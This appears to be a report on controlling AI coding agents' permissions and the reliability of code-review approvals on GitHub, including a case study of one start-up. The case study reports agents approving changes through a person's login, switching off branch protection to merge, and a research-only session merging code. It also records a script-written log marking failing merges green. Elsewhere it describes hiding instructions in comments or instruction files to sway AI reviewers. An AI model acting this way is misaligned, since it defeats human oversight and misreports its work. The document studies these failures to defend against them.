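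The company can also make the rules harder for an agent to change or bypass. *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets* (Kaschimer, 2026) points out that administrators can bypass GitHub's older branch protection by default, and that in a small team the administrator is usually a developer too. With rulesets, GitHub's newer system, the company names exactly who may bypass a rule. If it sets them for the whole organisation, nobody can edit them from the repository's own settings, according to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository*. The few people with organisation-wide rights can then keep a separate account for that work and never log in to it on a machine where an agent runs. The files that configure the agent need similar protection, and GitHub recommends requiring a named team to approve changes to them.

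### An example: adding a column to a live table

Suppose the invoicing company that fixed its date format now wants to print a purchase-order number on each invoice, which requires a new column in the live `invoices` table. A developer gives the job to an agent that runs in a hosted container under its own identity.

| Step | Identity | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the migration | Agent | Push to one branch, open a pull request, change anything in the development database | Approve, merge, deploy, edit repository rules, connect to production |
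| Test it | Test job | Read the branch, create and delete a temporary database | Read production passwords, write to the repository |
| Approve and merge | A colleague | Approve the pull request, merge it once the tests pass | Change the merge conditions, read the production password |
| Approve the release | The developer who started the session | Approve the waiting deployment | Approve the pull request, read the production password |
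| Run the migration | Deployment job | Alter tables in the invoicing database until the job ends | Delete the server or its backups, write to the repository |
| Use the new column | Invoicing application | Read and write rows | Alter or delete tables |
| Maintain the rules | Administrator, on a separate account | Edit branch protection and deployment rules | Start agent sessions |

The agent writes a one-statement migration that adds an optional column, then tries it on the development database. If the agent wipes that database by mistake, the developer rebuilds it. The test job then applies the migration to a temporary database filled with sample invoices and runs the application's tests.

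Migrations are kept in their own folder, and the company can require more approvals there than elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a check that does this with a policy file. The check reads the policy from the repository's default branch, so a pull request can't lower the number of approvals it needs. Here, one colleague's approval is enough. The colleague's merge starts the deployment, and GitHub's rule against self-review prevents the colleague from approving that deployment, so the developer approves it instead. This lets two people run the whole process. The deployment job receives the database password only after the second approval.

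The remaining weakness is the migration itself. In PostgreSQL databases, altering a table requires the rights of its owner, who can also delete it, so the company can't issue a credential that can add columns but not remove them. If the agent's migration also dropped an old column, the permissions listed in the table would all allow it, and only the colleague or an automated check for deletions could stop it.

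The arrangement also fails if the agent can use the developer's login, because it could then approve the release in the developer's name.

### When narrow permissions slow the work

Those are a lot of controls for a change to one column, and developers who find them tiresome will look for something quicker. Trębacz and colleagues found that frequent prompts pushed Codex users towards full access or very broad rules, such as one that allowed every command beginning with "python". Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts turned off. Strict controls on harmless actions can therefore leave a company less protected than looser ones would.

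It is sensible to give agents broad permissions where mistakes do little harm. An agent with a disposable database, for example, can delete tables without asking anyone. In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Strict permissions then apply only to the small share of work that reaches production.

This moves much of the effort into setup. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability. The owner of a hobby site might reasonably skip that work and rely on good backups, but a company that holds other businesses' invoices has a much weaker case for doing so.

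### Emergency access

Some repairs can't wait for a pull request, and sometimes the deployment service itself is broken. A company with no approved way to make emergency repairs will probably end up with a production password in somebody's notes, where an agent may find it.

Suppose a fault locks the `invoices` table on a Saturday night. The engineer on call opens an incident record stating which system they need to access and why. After a second person approves the request, a credential service alerts the security team and issues the engineer a new credential, which works only on the invoicing database and is valid for one hour. The engineer connects through a gateway that records each command. After an hour, the database rejects the credential, and the engineer needs a new approval to continue. If no one else can be reached to approve the request, the written procedure can let the engineer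 proceed alone, provided that the alert still goes out and the review still happens.

On the next working day, someone who took no part in the repair checks the recorded commands against the incident. The reviewer confirms that the credential has expired and asks for a pull request for any lasting change, so that the next deployment doesn't undo the repair.

By default, GitHub lets administrators force a deployment past the rules. This is fast, but it's a poor way to handle emergencies because the permission never expires and doesn't require a second person. The company can turn it off so that nobody can force a deployment to production. For urgent merges, it can use a ruleset that lets an emergency group bypass the branch rules, and keep that group empty until an incident requires a member.

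The engineer, not the agent, should hold the emergency credential. The agent can still read logs and draft commands for the engineer to check and run, which adds a few minutes. Koch would also give every exception an exact scope and an expiry time, so that an emergency exception can't stay open and cover two weeks of ordinary merges. If the same team asks for emergency access every week, the normal process is probably too slow and needs fixing.

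## Does a recorded approval show that a second person made the decision?

An approval on GitHub shows that a second person made the decision only if no one else uses the approver's account. At Bashi AI, a London start-up, agents worked through the engineers' logins, so approvals there didn't show this.

Manji, Bashi's technical lead, found 71 merges into main from 3 to 16 October (27% of 263) whose only approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. By 16 October, 43 of those changes had reached production.

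### How the study traced approvals to agents

The study covers all 786 pull requests that Bashi merged between 21 July, when it created the repository, and 16 October. For each one, Manji collected GitHub's records of the reviews, commits, test runs and merge, then compared them with saved transcripts of the Claude Code sessions on the lead's own computer. If a transcript shows that a session ran an approval command and GitHub recorded an approval from the lead's account within ten minutes, the study attributes the approval to that session. It allows more time for scripts that wait for tests. A hand check of 15 approvals and 15 merges found one error, a merge matched to the wrong agent command.

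The study links agents to 657 of the 786 pull requests. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. The other 428 had no marker but came from the lead's account, which agents usually operated. Where transcripts survived, they show that an agent session opened 330 of 342 such pull requests.

The lead ran many sessions in parallel. Some wrote code. A "project-management" session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, usually through a script that first confirmed that every check had passed on the current version. An "orchestrator" session ran the merges. All of them used the lead's GitHub account, which had permission to open, approve and merge pull requests and to change the branch protection rules.

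The team began working under its approval rule on 28 September. Between then and 16 October, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests from colleagues, and an agent submitted every approval. Manji also found that an agent's command or script made all but seven of that account's 317 merges.

All 71 merges that relied on these approvals came from the engineers' accounts, and 57 of them carried agent markers. In those 57, an agent helped write the change and an agent submitted the only approval, but GitHub's history looks like one colleague checking another's work.

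### A test for each merge

Manji tested whether the evidence for each merge existed before the merge and applied to the exact version merged. The test requires the pull request's author, its merge time and the identifier of its last commit (the head).

1. List the approvals that accounts other than the author's gave before the merge. Leave out any that GitHub or a person dismissed, and any that the same reviewer replaced with a later review.
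2. If none of these approvals names the head commit, the merge fails.
3. List the runs of the required check on the head commit that started before the merge. If there are none, the merge fails.
4. Take the run that started last. The merge passes if that run succeeded and finished before the merge, and fails otherwise.

Two pull requests from 14 October give opposite results. Agents had built a redesign of the product's screens as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the branch of the one below it. Only the bottom one, #1337, targeted main. The agent first merged the seven upper ones downwards, in the 58-second burst described earlier, and later merged #1337. Times are in UTC.

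| | #1337, into main | #1344, into a working branch |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 18:06:44 | 17:16:56 |
| Approval of the head commit | 17:51:59, from an engineer's account | None; the approval named an earlier commit |
| Required check on the head commit | Ran from 18:06:05 to 18:06:30 and passed | First run started at 17:27:29 |
| Result | Pass | Fail, on approval and on testing |

An engineer's account approved pull request #1344 a few minutes before the agent merged it. At 17:16:47 the agent merged #1345, the pull request stacked on top of it, into #1344's branch. This added a commit, so #1344 had a new head that nobody had approved or tested. The agent merged #1344 nine seconds later. The check eventually passed, but it started ten minutes after the merge, so it couldn't have informed the decision to merge.

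The study's 786 merges include 63 from an automated updating tool. Applied to the other 723, the test gives these results:

| Period and destination | Merges | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 27 September, all branches | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 59 | 41 |
| 3 to 16 October, main | 263 | 263 |
| 3 to 16 October, other branches | 10 | 4 |

In the first period, administrators could merge without approval and usually did. The required check had passed before 379 of the 391 merges, but 264 merges had no approval from a second account, and another 22 had approval only for an earlier version.

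Every merge should pass the test where branch protection is switched on, so the test is most useful for finding merges that protection didn't cover. Bashi ran it only once, for the study, but it needs only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub for a repository of this size, so a company could run it every night.

### Three ways the evidence failed

In the first failure, agents switched protection off. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it for administrators and, with its helpers, merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule at 16:19. From 30 September, during the security repairs, scripts removed the rule for administrators before each merge and restored it immediately afterwards. This eventually became a built-in step of the merge script.

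The transcripts contain a matching change to the protection settings for every unapproved merge into main or production between 28 September and 2 October. But they can't show changes that a person made on GitHub's website, and Bashi's GitHub plan didn't let the study retrieve the organisation's audit log. The history of the settings therefore depends on the transcripts and on a change log that agents helped to write.

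That log was wrong about four merges on 1 October. After a re-run of a failed test job, the merge script read the pull request's combined status, a summary of its checks, instead of the required check on the head commit. As a result, it merged four pull requests as if their tests had passed, and the log listed them as green. The required check had failed on three of them, and on the fourth no run had started before the merge. Branch protection would normally have caught the mistake, but it was off for the repairs. The harm may have been slight, because the failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day. Bashi has since changed the script to read the required check.

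The third failure involved the stack. Bashi's branch protection covered only main and production. On those branches, GitHub dismissed an approval as soon as a new commit changed the head, but on the working branches it left #1344's outdated approval in place. Anyone who counts approvals from a repository export will include that outdated approval.

Manji does not class the stack merges as violations. Gating only the combined change is a reasonable design, but it relies heavily on the final approval, which here covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files. An engineer's account gave that approval 34 minutes after the last of the seven merges. The same account had already approved the eight parts separately. The records can't show how closely the engineer read the combined change.

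### Whose account, and whose decision

All 263 merges into main pass the test, including the 71. The test establishes which login approved a change, but not whose judgement settled the matter. At Bashi, the transcripts also show which agent session sent the command, though this still doesn't establish who made the decision.

Nobody recorded which of the 71 merges the lead had personally decided to approve, so nobody can now tell which, if any, lacked a human decision.

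Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, reach a similar conclusion from the documentation of four coding tools and of GitHub's controls. They write that an approval records that a party with authority performed an action, not what that party understood. The gap is older than agents, since reviewers have always been able to approve code they haven't read. They also separate whether a mechanism forces a check from whether a person performs it, two questions that people tend to merge. From 3 October, Bashi's branch protection required an approval before every merge into main, but it could not ensure that a person gave it.

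The other 192 merges had approvals from the two engineers' accounts. Agents may have submitted some of these too, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers to check. One engineer described using review agents that read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. By this account, the engineer then checks the findings and decides whether to post them. When asked to rate from 1 to 5 whether they had read and understood every changed line, one engineer answered 3 and the other answered 4.

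An approval given that way reflects a person's decision, but a person who starts from an agent's findings may miss the same problems the agent missed. Both engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One ran a test five times locally, and it failed three times, although the automated run had passed.

Even when a person makes the decision, the recorded approval can leave out its conditions. On 16 October, the same engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise be mistaken for a valid one. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix. The engineer could have chosen "Request changes", which blocks the merge on a protected branch.

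All of this evidence comes from one repository and a team of three, and full enforcement had lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents under study, managed both engineers, chose which incidents to record, and used Claude to help with the analysis and writing. The transcripts are confidential, so outsiders can't check the counts, and no auditor has tested the evidence. Still, a company preparing for an audit had little reason to invent findings this awkward. Other companies can't estimate their own rate from the 27%, because the rate depends on how a company divides the work. But at any company, an agent that can use a reviewer's login can submit an approval in the reviewer's name.

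### Why studies of public repositories would miss this

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, classified 29,585 pull requests from public repositories that use five AI coding tools. They treat the first account to commit as the initiator and the account that merged as the approver. Their six classes are based on whether each of these is an agent or a human, with separate classes for pull requests that nobody merged.

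Agents initiated at least 96% of the pull requests linked to Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while humans initiated at least 95.6% of those linked to OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. Automated accounts carried out only 54 merges, or 0.24% of all merges. A person had reviewed the change before 33 of those merges. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person may have set up automatic merging in advance. Chung and Hassan conclude that people still hold almost all the authority to merge.

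Chung and Hassan's method can't establish that for agents that use people's accounts. It counts an account as an agent if GitHub labels it a bot or if its name contains a word such as "copilot" or "claude", and counts every other account as human. It would almost certainly have counted Bashi's 71 merges as human-initiated and human-approved. The difference between the tools may also partly reflect whose account each tool commits under. Chung and Hassan acknowledge that the logs record who executed a merge but not who decided on it. Their data are also getting old, since more than 90% of the pull requests date from the second and third quarters of 2025.

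Often no second person is involved. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) found that a single human handled the review and any modification in 88.7% of agents' pull requests, and that two or more people took part in the other 11.3%. One-person oversight was the most common pattern even in large projects. Public projects usually haven't promised anyone a second reviewer, so this isn't a failure. But a company that has promised one can't keep that promise by using these tools the way most people do.

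### Repository settings that keep two people involved

Manji discusses four remedies relevant to the 71 approvals, none of which Bashi had tried by 19 October. Bashi planned to adopt three before its audit: separate agent identities, approval by a code owner who is a person, and approval of the last push by someone other than whoever pushed it. The fourth is a rule that GitHub applies only to its own coding agent, so it would not cover Bashi's agents, which ran Claude Code.

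If the agent had had its own identity, its name would have appeared on the 71 approvals. Those approvals could still have satisfied the rule, because on GitHub the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it review them. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) describes new data fields that identify Copilot's reviews, but those fields can't identify an agent that reviews through an engineer's login.

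Giving agents separate identities can create a new gap by letting one person both order a change and approve it. At Bashi, agents had opened 185 of the 263 merged pull requests through the lead's account. The rule against approving one's own work barred that account from approving them, so an engineer's account had to. If the agents had used their own identity, the lead would not have been the author, and the rule would not have stopped the lead from ordering a change and then approving it.

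GitHub closes that gap for Copilot by not counting the requester's approval toward the required number. This rule would probably have changed none of the 71, since the lead's account was approving changes from the engineers' accounts, not changes the lead had requested. It would, however, preserve the separation that Bashi would otherwise lose by giving agents their own identity.

Companies that use other agents need an equivalent. Claude Approvals, a pull request check now in public beta, can require two people for a change, and the author may count as one of them. For a pull request that an agent opened, the two should be the requester and one colleague. Anthropic warns that if only one person is required, the author alone can be enough. The check blocks a merge only if the company makes it a required check on GitHub.

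Of the remedies, requiring approval from a human code owner would have the most effect on the 71 merges. Code owners are the users or teams that a repository's CODEOWNERS file lists as responsible for certain paths, and branch protection can require an owner's approval. Extra CODEOWNERS's *Why use an extra check?* notes that GitHub documents only users and teams as owners, so a person must still approve after an automated app has done so. If Bashi had listed only people and given its agents a separate identity, each of the 71 merges would have had to wait for one of those people. The list alone would have achieved nothing, because agents were using the lead's account, which would presumably have been on it.

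GitHub's *About code owners* explains that one owner's approval is enough even if the CODEOWNERS file lists several, and that anyone with write access can approve changes to a path whose owner field is blank. The file itself needs an owner, or an agent could propose a new list of owners and have another agent approve it. If an agent adds itself as an owner, its new status doesn't apply to that pull request, because GitHub uses the version of the file on the branch the pull request would merge into.

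GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a more direct option, a ruleset rule that requires a set number of approvals from a named team, such as two from the security team for any change to the login code. The company must keep agents' accounts out of that team.

Requiring someone other than the pusher to approve the last push would have had a smaller and less certain effect. The merge script updated branches through the lead's account, so for some of the 71, the same account had made the last push and given the approval. The setting would have rejected those approvals if GitHub counts such an update as a reviewable push, which Manji hasn't tested. It would not have rejected approvals where an engineer's account had pushed last.

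A few less prominent settings also affect whether a second person's judgement counts:

- If a reviewer requests changes and is then unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection by default, according to GitHub. An agent with write access could do so too. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) lets administrators name the people who may dismiss reviews.
- Anyone with write access can also set the result of a required check, unless an administrator ties the check to one particular app. GitHub also accepts a skipped check as if it had passed.
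- A policy setting controls whether workflows can approve pull requests. GitHub introduced it because a user could otherwise have a workflow approve the user's own change, so administrators should check that it doesn't allow this.

Protecting the working branches as well would have stopped the stack merges, but it would also have prevented an agent from pushing its edits straight to them, because a branch that requires reviews accepts changes only through pull requests. The rule's name pattern would also have to match those branches. According to GitHub's *Managing a branch protection rule*, a single asterisk doesn't match names that contain a slash, as many working branch names do.

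A merge queue would reduce the need for repeat approvals, because it tests each change against the latest main without anyone updating the branch. GitHub dismissed 106 approvals at Bashi between 28 September and 16 October because the head commit had changed, and 29 of those dismissals followed a routine update from main. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort", so these repeat approvals pass the test but add almost no scrutiny. Bashi had prepared its tests for a merge queue but hadn't switched the queue on.

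All of these settings depend on keeping agents out of people's accounts. The vendor Charlie Labs advises companies to protect human credentials and keep agents off the required reviewing team. Written instructions to an agent are a poor substitute for these controls. On 19 August, a Bashi session told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests, and the team found out only from a routine query. An agent's own note that a person agreed isn't evidence of the decision either, because the agent could write the same note without asking. Manji recommends that the person approve from an identity no agent can use.

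For Bashi, that would have meant the lead or an engineer personally approving 71 more changes in 14 days, about five a day.

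## Can an AI reviewer give the required approval?

Since 1 September 2026, GitHub has let companies count approvals from Copilot's code review toward a repository's required number. According to GitHub, the feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can turn it on for an organisation or a single repository and choose which file paths Copilot may approve, so they could let it approve changes to documentation but not to the login code. If someone pushes a new commit after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval. Where the feature is off, Copilot's reviews still assess whether the pull request is ready to approve, but only as advice.

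These approvals carry Copilot's own name, so the record is more accurate than at Bashi, where agents approved changes through a person's account. Whether they can replace a colleague's approval depends on what the company wants a second reviewer to do: catch errors, stop one party from acting alone, or take responsibility for the decision.

Anthropic's review service, Code Review, runs several agents on each pull request and posts their findings as comments. It doesn't approve pull requests, and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says approval is "still a human call". It also doesn't block merges by default. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, its GitHub check always ends as "neutral", which never stops a merge. A company that wants to block merges can have its own pipeline read the number of important findings and reject the merge if there are any. The pipeline should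 also reject a merge when the count is missing, because a review that crashes or times out ends as "neutral" too. In Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review loop*, a code owner's approval is still mandatory alongside the findings.

Adding an AI veto to a required human approval can only make merging harder, so a fault the AI misses leaves the company no worse off, provided the human reviewer stays as careful as before. If an AI approval replaces the human one, a fault the AI misses can reach the shared branch without human approval.

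### The case for replacing human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over most review, for three reasons. The first is that agents can serve every goal of code review, which Monperrus lists as finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. The second is that human review of agent-written code gives no real assurance and can't keep up. The third is that human review now costs more than it is worth. Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

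The claim that people can't keep up has good support. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

The claim that human review gives no assurance is weaker. Monperrus says that reviews of agents' code turn into rubber stamps, but cites a 2015 paper on Microsoft, which predates coding agents. Human reviews still catch problems, as the Bashi engineer's local test run did.

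Monperrus notes that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. Agent reviews are cheaper than an engineer's time in many cases, with Anthropic's costing $15–25 on average. Monperrus also describes agent reviews as "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable", but Anthropic's take 20 minutes on average, and the same model can give different verdicts on the same code.

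Monperrus gives no measurements of the spread of knowledge and concedes that teams may lose informal conversations that matter. Researchers have tested the premise about defect detection the most.

### How many faults AI reviewers catch

Much of Monperrus's evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported issues in open-source projects. Code review is a different task, because the reviewer has to notice unknown faults in someone else's code.

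Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested the second task directly. They collected bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source repositories, and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. Agents then reviewed 1,000 of these pull requests without being told that they contained bugs. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five top-ranked comments, at about $3 per review. Five months earlier, the best figure had been 47.7%.

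Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and Opus 5 found 79.6% of those. It also found 64.2% of the other half, which the reviewers had missed. This is the strongest result in Monperrus's favour. But the agent missed about a fifth of the bugs that the reviewers had caught, and the benchmark contains only bugs that people eventually noticed, so nobody knows how many bugs both would have missed.

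Performance is likely to be lower on a company's own code. On 800 further tasks from two private repositories at one large company, it fell by as much as 25.5%. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the diff alone, which explained about a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen some of the public code and the fixes in training.

Most of the agents' failures were in diagnosis. They opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They also relied too heavily on written claims about the code. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because the code comment and the pull request description both described it as working as intended. This weakness matters a great deal for approvals because the author of a change writes both.

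Yang and colleagues measured comments, but an approver has to give a verdict. Shen and colleagues tested AI models' verdicts on 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models could run the code and write their own tests.

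| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The reviewers rejected a correct patch in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. Shen and colleagues found that about one in six Django patches that pass the original tests fail the stricter ones. At these rates, about one in eleven patches approved by a reviewer as good as Opus 5.5 at high effort would be faulty. That is a useful improvement for a few cents per review, but a company shouldn't treat the reviewer's approval as proof that the code is correct.

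The stricter tests may make the reviewers look worse than they were. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not have required what the failing test checked, so accepting some of them could have been reasonable. Without those patches, the results no longer show that more effort helps. People did not review the same patches, so the experiment can't compare the reviewers with a human colleague. Shen and colleagues mostly work for a company whose product uses AI review as a gate, so they had no obvious interest in finding that "no setting is a strong gate".

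Two other benchmarks gave lower detection rates. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reported that four review tools, including Claude Code and Codex, identified about 40% of its issues. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the best of nine systems detected about a third of known defects. Both results probably understate what current models can do, because detection has improved quickly, the first result dates from March 2026, and the second comes from older models such as GPT-5.2.

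Pereira and colleagues also found that the usefulness of a reviewer's comments is a poor indicator of how many defects it finds. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. Vendors' own figures also don't show how many defects their reviewers miss. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that more than 80% of developers' reactions to OpenAI's internal reviewer were positive. GitHub's announcement gives no accuracy figures for Copilot's approvals.

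False alarms are a smaller problem for approvals because a person can look at any change the AI reviewer doesn't approve, but they can still waste a lot of time. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse.

The best coverage in Yang and colleagues' data, 82.1% of the bugs, came from combining the findings of separate human and AI reviews. The same paper cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found more minor issues but no more serious ones. A person who reads the AI's findings first may look only where the AI looked. Reviewing the change before opening the AI's comments could bring coverage closer to the combined figure.

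### When the reviewer and the author are the same model

A colleague usually has different blind spots from the author, but another session of the same model may not. Trębacz reports that OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator are both part of the same Codex model. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 agent-written pull requests on public GitHub that an AI product had reviewed. The same product had written and reviewed 208,145 of them, and for Copilot's pull requests the share was 95.7%. The share written and reviewed by the same model may be lower, because one product can run different models.

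A model reviewing its own code might rate it too highly or miss the kinds of faults it tends to make. The first problem looks easier to fix. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own patches as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between solutions without knowing who wrote them. They showed little self-preference, and it was no longer significant once the code had a uniform style. Running the review in a fresh session, without naming the author, should therefore remove much of the bias.

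Shared blind spots are harder to remove. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised the share to 56.7%.

This doesn't prove that the improvement came from using different models. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Only ten of the 30 pieces were code, and on those the original model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. Song also couldn't check the same-model results against raw output. A company that wants AI approval should still prefer a different, equally capable model, because it costs little and may help. But even the mixed pair missed 43% of the planted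 errors.

### Stopping one party from acting alone

Under segregation of duties, a dishonest developer needs approval from a colleague, who may refuse and also report the attempt. An AI reviewer can't take a bribe or give in to a senior colleague, but whoever wrote the change can manipulate the AI in ways that wouldn't work on a person.

The author of a change can influence an AI reviewer by changing its instructions. GitHub says that Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review, not the branch it will merge into, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. An author could therefore add a line to the pull request telling Copilot to ignore the payment files, and Copilot would review the change under that instruction. The instruction files therefore need the same protection as the coding agent's own configuration files. Copilot also reads `AGENTS.md`,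 `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md`, `REVIEW.md` and the repository's agent skills, so these need protection too.

Instructions can also accidentally exempt agents' work from review. Anthropic lists machine-authored branches among the things teams commonly tell Code Review to skip. Skipping them makes sense for routine dependency updates, but the same rule could exclude every branch that a coding agent writes.

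An author can also hide instructions in the code, for example in a comment that tells the reviewer to approve. Monperrus calls this a new kind of attack with no complete defence. Developers can also request another review after Copilot declines a change, and because its verdict may vary between runs, the same change may pass on a later attempt. A sensible rule would require a person to review any change that Copilot has declined, and require a record of every review request.

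The company also needs someone other than the author to operate the reviewer. A person who both directs the coding agent and controls the reviewer's settings can get any change approved. Separating these roles is hard in a small team. At Bashi, an AI reviewer under the technical lead's control would have added little separation.

Copilot's approvals may also weaken GitHub's rule that whoever asks its coding agent for a change can't approve it. GitHub's announcement doesn't exclude pull requests that Copilot wrote from Copilot's approval. If the repository requires only one approval, one person could apparently request a change, let Copilot write and approve it, and merge it. Requiring a person from a named team to approve as well would prevent this, but it would lose the time that AI approval was meant to save.

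An AI reviewer can stop a developer from releasing code entirely on their own terms if someone else operates it and the developer can't change its settings. It then works much like a required check that somebody else maintains. But it doesn't ensure that a second person knows about the change. Sathyanarayanan, the auditor quoted earlier, treats that awareness as the minimum, and AI-only approval doesn't meet it unless the company separately tells someone else about each change.

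### Who answers for the approval

If a human reviewer approves a harmful change, the company can ask why and hold that person accountable. An AI reviewer can produce an explanation but can't bear consequences. Monperrus accepts that automated approval "leaves an accountability gap", and would govern such approval like any other automated quality gate, with people handling uncertain and high-risk changes.

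An AI reviewer is like a test suite in that the company can hold people responsible for how it is used. Engineers can be held responsible for choosing adequate tests, and whoever decided that Copilot may approve certain files can be held responsible for that rule. But that person may never have seen the change that caused the harm. The developer who requested the change has seen it, or should have, but the second approval was meant to check that developer.

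A company that allows AI approval should decide in advance who is responsible for the rule allowing it and who is responsible for each change. It should record both names, because GitHub's approval record will show only Copilot's. If the company needs an independent person to take responsibility for a particular change, an AI reviewer can't give the approval.

### How compliance staff see it

Some companies preparing for audits are already considering AI approval. *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, an undated post by RK in the user community of Vanta, a compliance software company, describes a plan to drop human approvers for "certain tiers of changes". RK asks whether the AI's pass or fail result can count as the authorised control, whether anyone has completed a SOC 2 audit this way, and what evidence the auditor wanted. The post is one practitioner's question, not guidance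 from Vanta or an auditor, so it shows interest in the idea but not that auditors accept it.

Whether an AI reviewer can give the required approval depends partly on how the company's written control is worded. If the control requires review by a second engineer, Copilot's approval doesn't satisfy it, whatever GitHub's settings allow. To count AI approvals, the company would have to rewrite the control to say which changes an AI reviewer may approve and which still need a person.

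RK also asks how to stop Vanta's automated test of pull request approvals from flagging every merge approved only by an AI as a failure. An exemption from the test should cover only the changes that the written control lets an AI approve. If the company switches the test off for the whole repository, it will also miss merges that needed a person's approval and didn't get one.

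## Which agent changes need a human reviewer when there are hundreds a day?

A company's choice of which changes to let merge without human approval depends on what human review of agents' work achieves now and how many hours of review the company can supply.

### What people do with agents' pull requests

Three studies from 2026 look at this question in public GitHub repositories. They are not independent, because all three use the same 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, a dataset that labels pull requests by the coding agent that opened them. The data run from December 2024 to July 2025, so they describe older agents.

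*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of the agents' pull requests. AI agents alone reviewed about 23%, and a person visibly took part in reviewing the other 15.9%.

A comparison within the same repositories suggests that people don't neglect agents' work in particular. They took part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of other people's. But 25.9% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on people's. Duma and colleagues classed most of the rest as human review, a category that includes remarks like "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks". But they counted an approval without a comment as no review, so the figures probably understate how many changes people looked at.

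Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that in about 280 repositories, 9.6% of agents' pull requests merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. Nobody can review much code in two minutes, but the developer who launched the agent may have read the code before the pull request was opened. Owners or members of the repository launched at least 43.8% of the agents' pull requests. Many of the fast merges could therefore be one informed person accepting their own agent's work, which is a form of oversight but doesn't involve a second person.

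Differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to merge or close, even after Russo controlled for the size of the change, the agent, and the project's popularity and age. Only 7 of 316 repositories had a written policy on agents' contributions in force when an agent's pull request arrived. Most projects seem to decide by habit which agent changes a person should review.

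*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined whether the changes lasted by checking for reverts in the 90 days after each merge. It covered the 33,596 agent pull requests and added 4,027 from humans.

| Author of the change | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Human | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

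Only the Codex and Devin rates differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain, and the Claude Code rate is based on 267 changes. The method searches for commits with revert-style messages on the file that each pull request changed most, so it can count reverts of other changes to that file, and it misses faulty code that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert. Developers chose which tasks to give each agent, and Codex may have received easier ones.

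Most agents' changes had no visible human review, and four of the five agents had revert rates no higher than people's. These results don't show that review is useless, because Kraishan doesn't compare reviewed changes with similar unreviewed ones. Revert rates also miss mistakes that nobody noticed.

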